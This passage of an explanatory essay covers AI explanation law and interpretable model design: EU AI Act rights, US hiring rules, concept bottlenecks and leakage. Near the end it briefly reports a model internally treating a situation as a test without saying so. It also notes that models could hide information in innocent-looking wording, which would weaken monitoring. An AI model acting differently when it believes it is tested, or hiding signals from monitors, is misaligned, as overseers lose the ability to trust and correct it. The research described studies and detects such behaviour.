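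Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a heatmap. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which allows for systems that can't explain their output. A vendor could probably comply by providing a score, clear instructions on what it means, and figures for how often it is wrong. Adding a heatmap that clinicians tend to misread would not obviously bring the vendor closer to compliance.

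Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the deployer has to answer the request, while the provider only supplies the information needed. The right also applies to decisions in which a human takes part, so it covers many cases that the GDPR rule does not.

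The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A list of features would cover only part of this, because an employer, for example, would also have to say whether the software rejected the applicant automatically or a recruiter considered the score together with a reference.

Article 86 applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These include recruitment, education and access to essential services. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so Article 86 does not cover it. The article will therefore give a rejected job applicant a right to an explanation, but not a patient whose X-ray was misread.

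### What applies before December 2027

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain Article 13. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring software and other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under the European Union's *Article 113*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from listed exceptions that do not include Article 86. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes hiring software high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

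On the most natural reading, an applicant rejected by hiring software in use today has no claim under Article 86, even though Annex III already lists recruitment. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date unless their designs change significantly from then on. Any hiring software in use today is therefore either not yet high-risk or exempt for now.

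The exemption will last well beyond 2027 for some applicants. If an employer buys a résumé ranker in 2026 and its design never changes significantly, the Act's high-risk duties may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Hospitals may also not get the full benefit of Article 13. The amendment lets the European Commission limit this and several other requirements for products such as medical devices where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those limits.

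Enforcement is also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment passed, lists only five that had notified the Commission of a final central contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. For now, EU applicants who want reasons for an automated rejection have to rely on the GDPR.

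### Audits and notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A short, faithful list of features suits that duty well. No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons. States and cities have passed their own rules, mostly about notice or discrimination.

| Rule | What employers owe | Would a list of features satisfy it? |
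|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | A published bias audit each year, and notice to applicants before using the tool | No. The audit needs results for groups, and the notice needs only the traits the tool assesses |
| Illinois, video interviews (2020) | Advance notice to applicants of how the AI works and what types of characteristics it evaluates, plus consent | Partly, if it is general and comes before the interview |
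| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment (January 2026) | Notice that AI is in use, and no discriminatory use of it | No. It requires no reasons for a decision |
| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | The principal reasons for a rejection, with a chance to correct data and appeal | Largely, if the list is faithful and says how the AI contributed |
| California, civil rights rules (October 2025) | No discriminatory use of automated tools, and four years of records | No, although stored explanations could become evidence |
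| California, privacy rules (compliance due January 2027) | On request, an account of the logic and the result, if the tool largely replaces human judgement | Possibly, if applicants can understand it |

Colorado's version comes closest to a right to reasons. In 2025 the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The table describes the original text, which may differ from an employer's current duties.

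New York's audit can reveal the effect of a proxy, such as a career break, but explanations of individual decisions miss it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the women's ratio is 0.6. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

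*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers, and the required notices on 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

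### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Applicants could learn more from two lawsuits than from these rules. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, a large supplier of HR systems, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

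Those rulings exposed a vendor, not only its customers, to a discrimination claim. They did not decide whether the software discriminates, and they gave no applicant a right to an explanation. But the parties to such a case can demand documents and data from each other, which may show far more about a model than a dashboard does.

Job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like those of a credit agency. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to see the information about them and dispute mistakes. For example, if the software had recorded someone's ten years of experience as one year, that person could find and dispute the error, even if nobody explained the score.

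### Medical software that a clinician can check

US law also gives makers of some medical software a reason to make its advice reviewable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

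The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier remains a device however well a heatmap explains its output. The FDA clears such devices without explanations, as it did with the triage products. A program that recommends a drug based on a patient's recorded test results might qualify for the exemption. A list of the results it used would probably not be enough by itself, since the FDA's 2022 guidance also calls for a plain description of the program's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in tests.

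### Why an explanation may not show that a decision was wrong

The GDPR's right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods are poorly suited to this. They distinguish contesting a decision, which requires evidence that it was incorrect, from recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and finding out what to change to succeed next time.

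A correct decision here means one that follows the decision maker's own standards. Suppose a lender approves everyone with more than a 70% chance of repaying. Refusing an applicant is wrong if people with the same measured characteristics actually have more than a 70% chance of repaying. Otherwise the refusal is correct, even if the model's estimate of that chance is inaccurate.

A counterfactual explanation might show a rejected applicant that an almost identical applicant would have succeeded. This does not prove that the rejection was wrong. If both deserve the same decision, the mistake may be the approval. They may also deserve different decisions. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

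LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the opposite of what most people would expect. If most people are right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be inaccurate somewhere near this applicant. The refusal may still be correct. For example, if the model estimated her chance of repaying at 45% and the true figure is 40%, both are well below the 70% needed for approval.

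Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. Anchors might show that the model refuses nearly everyone with less than two years in their current job, even people whose salary should be enough for approval. That would reveal wrong refusals among similar applicants, but it wouldn't prove that this applicant was wrongly refused. Most models make errors on some similar cases, so finding one is weak evidence about a particular decision. And if the person's expectation is mistaken, a conflict between it and the explanation is not evidence about the decision.

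### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among models when the decision maker had no good reason to prefer one over another. Suppose a lender uses the same process to train ten models that are about equally accurate, and seven refuse an applicant while three approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

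That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but Freiesleben and colleagues also count such disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing the decision. The calculation alone doesn't support that, because the seven models may be right. Even a five-to-five split would show only that the lender had little basis for either answer.

An error in the applicant's data is much stronger evidence against a refusal. If she can prove that the lender recorded her income incorrectly, and the same model approves her with the correct figure, the lender could defend the refusal only by disputing its own model's result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and test a limited number of other inputs.

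The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the model never used. A student whose work software flags as cheating could show earlier drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the school has no model that can score handwritten notes, so a person has to judge them.

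They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three. The case is strongest for the data, because the Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that people can check the personal data a company holds about them. The right to express a point of view fits new evidence fairly well. The claim to learn about disagreement between models is much weaker, because it depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on a passage about minimising errors in the GDPR's introductory recitals. The Court has not adopted this reading.

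Companies would also object to the cost. They would have to train several models, let outsiders query them at some risk to trade secrets, and pay staff to read what people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support a meaningful challenge, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They consider a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, even if that evidence wouldn't be enough to overturn the decision. Some counterfactuals are very useful by that standard.

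The clearest case is discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have received an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has good grounds to demand a review, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left discrimination and other ethical objections out of their analysis, so this case doesn't contradict it.

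A counterfactual often establishes only part of a case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If better test results would have got him interviews, then the tests decided the matter. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered his results and had little to do with how well he could do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same results and the same counterfactual might have none.

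The number of counterfactuals to check also grows quickly with the number of protected traits. A model that rejects a Black woman may still reject her if only her race is changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept her if both are changed. Even if each trait has only one alternative value, three traits give seven combinations to test, and five give 31.

Counterfactuals can also help someone argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. The model has probably learned that vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. He has to know quite a lot about nutrition and his illness to argue this,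 so Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the model and the field and can suggest what to test.

A company that wants to avoid a challenge can choose a true but harmless counterfactual. It can tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have been enough without mentioning that a different race would have been too. This is the main weakness of the Court's suggestion in CK's case, because the Court didn't specify who chooses which data to vary. Letting applicants test their own changes, as Huang and Grote propose, would take much of that choice away from the company.

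## Models built to show their reasons

A company can choose a harmless explanation only when the explanation is separate from the model. If an employer publishes the short formula it uses to rank applicants, anyone can work out every change that would have gotten an applicant an interview. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models, and that attaching explanations to black boxes mostly helps bad practices continue.

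### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument is about explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always matched the black box, people could use it instead. A model that matches only 90% of the time gives wrong explanations for one decision in ten, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong have no good reason to trust the explanations or the black box.

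A model built to imitate another can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

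The first half of Rudin's argument doesn't cover every explanation. "Another $200 of income would have been enough" can be exactly true, and the lender can confirm it by running the model again, but it could not replace the model. She objects that such statements leave out too much. For example, COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge could see this omission in a published formula but not in a counterfactual about earlier arrests.

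An approximate explanation can still help someone who can check it, such as a developer looking for faults. Rudin partly agrees, saying many explanation methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, though she would prefer to call them "summaries" or "trends". She also accepts that an added explanation would have revealed that a pneumonia detector relied on the word "portable" on X-rays. Her argument is therefore strongest for individual decisions that nobody can check in time.

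### Additive models

An additive model keeps the form of the employer's formula but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, and each curve f gives the points for one feature. One common training method starts with flat curves and goes through the features many times, bending one curve slightly at each step to reduce the remaining error. To score an applicant, the program reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds up the results.

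Unlike a feature attribution, the curve for experience also shows whether a fifth year would raise the score.

The best-known example, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, is a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped more of them survive. The training data recorded only the outcome after that treatment.

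Suppose asthma takes 2 points off the risk score and a hospital sends home everyone who scores below 5. A patient who would score 6 without asthma scores 4 with it, and is sent home without the care that made asthma look safe. In an additive model, the doctors can see the −2 and set it to zero. They still need to know from other sources why it is there, because the curve shows only what the model learned. If the developers retrain the model without the asthma feature, it may learn the same pattern from a related one, such as asthma medication.

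Separate curves can't represent interactions, such as points that an applicant gets only for having both experience and a good test result. Developers can add a term for the pair, drawn as a coloured grid. But 30 features have 435 possible pairs, and a model with hundreds of grids is no longer easy to read.

### The cost in accuracy on tables

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is good for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. In 2018, the company FICO ran a credit-scoring competition and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes, and her own team won a prize with an additive model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%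 on the same data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

A very short model, trained on data from Broward County, Florida, also has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is a weaker test than matching the best machine learning. Rudin also cites comparisons in which standard machine-learning methods predicted arrests about as well as readable models.

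The algorithm behind the three rules minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Another algorithm produces scoring sheets with whole-number points:

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest within three years | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

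A person released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. The total of 2 points corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with the same record gets one point for the arrests but loses one for age, and the total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%.

Rudin explains these results by the large number of models that fit a typical data set about equally well. If there are many of them and they differ from each other, at least one is probably simple, so a readable model is worth looking for, though it may not exist. Most of her examples also come from her own projects. She does acknowledge that readable models take effort to build, since finding the best short model is a hard computing problem and requires people who know the field. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring sheet by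 hand.

### Prototype networks

A short formula over pixels would be useless, so readable image models need a different design. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, express the common view that transparent models often lack the capacity for such complex data, which makes added explanations necessary. Rudin disagrees. She starts from the way experts explain a photograph to each other, by pointing to parts of it and saying why they matter. Her group's prototype network does something similar:

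1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. It compares each cell with stored prototypes, which are parts of training images, such as the head of one particular clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the image.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

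Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow's head, with a weight of 5, and 0.6 to its throat, with a weight of 4. The sparrow's score is 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9. If the similarities for another species are 0.7 and 0.4, with the same weights, its score is 3.5 + 1.6 = 5.1, so the network classifies the bird as a clay-coloured sparrow. These terms are the calculation itself, so they show how the network reached its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, though harder to train.

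But the network can treat two image parts as similar when a person would not, because step 2 compares lists of numbers instead of pictures. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show what made the parts similar. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious, as when a bird's head matches a piece of bark. A match that looks sensible is more dangerous. A radiologist who sees one lung nodule next to another will assume that the network compared their shapes, when it may have responded to grain that the same scanner left in both images.

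### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its decisions from named properties. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first stage predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage calculates the grade from those ten values alone.

Suppose the second stage uses the formula 0.5 + 1 × narrowing + 0.75 × bone spurs, with each concept rated from 0 to 3. The first stage rates narrowing 1 and bone spurs 2, so the arthritis score is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its rating to 0, which lowers the score to 1.5. With a heatmap, the radiologist could see that the model had responded to that spot but could not correct the mistake.

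Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of the model's concept mistakes substantially improved its accuracy. They simulated these corrections with the known labels, so the result shows what accurate corrections achieve. Real clinicians will miss some mistakes, and in one small experiment explanations based on attributes raised their confidence in wrong predictions too.

Training requires concept labels as well as correct answers. Developers can train the two stages separately, or together by minimising

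error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ lets the first stage adjust its concept values to improve the answer, which can make the model more accurate but the concepts less reliable.

### The cost in accuracy on images

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. Koh and colleagues measured typical errors of 0.418 to 0.435 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. In identifying 200 species of birds, the bottleneck models were less accurate, with 75.7% to 80.1% correct compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network.

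*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six concept models, including Koh and colleagues' design and several newer ones, with an ordinary network. Three pass only yes-or-no concepts to the second stage, and the others pass graded values or longer lists of numbers.

| Photographs | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded or richer concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
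| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

The loss of accuracy therefore ranges from none to almost total, depending largely on whether the concepts contain enough information. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 kinds of object, and even with perfectly correct yes-or-no labels for those concepts, a classifier got only about 12% right.

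### Concept scores that carry hidden information

The graded models score 71% to 75%, compared with that 12%, so their extra accuracy must come from something other than whether each part is present. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a first stage rates "black wings" at 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both values mean "yes" to a reader, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The displayed reason is "black wings", although the deciding information is in the second decimal place. Someone who corrects the value to 1 erases that information.

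Alshami and colleagues measured leakage with a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). The score is how much a predicted concept value reveals about the answer, minus how much the concept's true label reveals. The yes-or-no models leaked almost nothing, while the others leaked more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a popular way to recover accuracy, representing each concept by a longer list of numbers, tends to increase leakage.

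Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the answers worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. One test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that stays accurate must be using other information from them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) runs this test and a second one on a new design and finds no sign of leakage, but finds strong leakage in an older design with continuous concept values.

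Some designs openly let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that blocking that information can badly reduce these models' accuracy. A vendor could still call such a product a concept model, so a buyer should ask how accurate it is when it uses only the concepts.

The concepts may also be wrong in a way that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. Alshami and colleagues tested models on artificial bird pictures in which one feature had been replaced by another. The models detected the new feature in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance, although most had predicted concepts correctly about 95% of the time on ordinary photographs. They had apparently memorised which features go with which species. The usual training labels encourage this. Koh and colleagues, for instance, gave every bird of a species the same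 concept labels, so a network could recognise the species and infer its features from that.

Heatmaps for individual concepts point to the same problem. For the bird photographs, only 26% to 40% of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the correct body part, and for Pascal-Part only 6% to 7% did. Part of this may be due to Grad-CAM itself, since a sharper method placed 53% to 68% of its heatmap on the correct part of the bird.

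### Turning a trained network into a concept model

Experts' concept labels are expensive, and the concepts they choose may not be enough for the task. Newer methods therefore take concepts from a network that already works. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, do this in four steps:

1. Record the trained network's internal values for many images, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that re-expresses the values through units of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one concept.
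2. Show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a linear formula with few non-zero weights.

Naming and marking the concepts cost De Santis and colleagues about $0.16 each, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 they used for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They limited the formula so that about five concepts accounted for 95% of the total contributions to a class score.

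| Task | Converted model | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Bird species | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 72.8% | 79.4% |

In one image, the converted model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concept names for the birds with random words and having the images labelled again. The real names gave better accuracy than the random words when three to five concepts accounted for a decision. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so the accuracy no longer depended on the names' meanings. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and the first stage is still a black box.

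The converted model is also a different model from the original, so it explains the actual calculation behind a diagnosis only if the hospital uses it to make the diagnosis. A hospital that keeps the original network and uses the converted one to explain it relies on an imitation that sometimes disagrees with the original, which is what Rudin objects to.

Other methods give people more control over the concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses language models to score the extracted concepts and drops those that describe shortcuts, such as the background. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds concepts that users request but the extraction missed. For example, a hospital could request "chest drain" to see whether a classifier for collapsed lungs relies on it.

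### Few studies use these designs

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 82.2% used only post hoc methods, 12.1% combined them with readable models, and 5.7% used only readable models. Seven studies (1.9%) used concept, prototype or causal designs. The review covers only research concerned with explanation or trust, so such designs probably make up a smaller share of cancer imaging research as a whole.

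Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep models secret, so Rudin suggests changing the rules. Her stronger proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. That would give buyers a figure they now rarely see, although a company could make its black box look necessary by putting little effort into the alternative.

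### Large language models

No readable model has abilities similar to those of a large language model, so neither proposal would help much with language models. But an employer that needs only a small part of those abilities could have a language model extract years of experience and test results from résumés, then rank applicants with a published formula. This would work like a concept bottleneck and have the same weakness, since an applicant's name could still influence a graded rating for "communication skills".

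Researchers are developing ways to read a language model's internal activity. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The original lens averages many measurements, some very noisy. The new version groups similar internal states and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings.

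*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal activity into sentences. One language model turns a list of internal values into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. During tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, which matters because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, the two models could pass information through wording that means something else to a human reader, much as a concept score can carry a hidden signal.

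Researchers still cannot fully explain language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning less useful for catching faults. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough as the main safeguard. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which an employer using a vendor's hosted model doesn't have.
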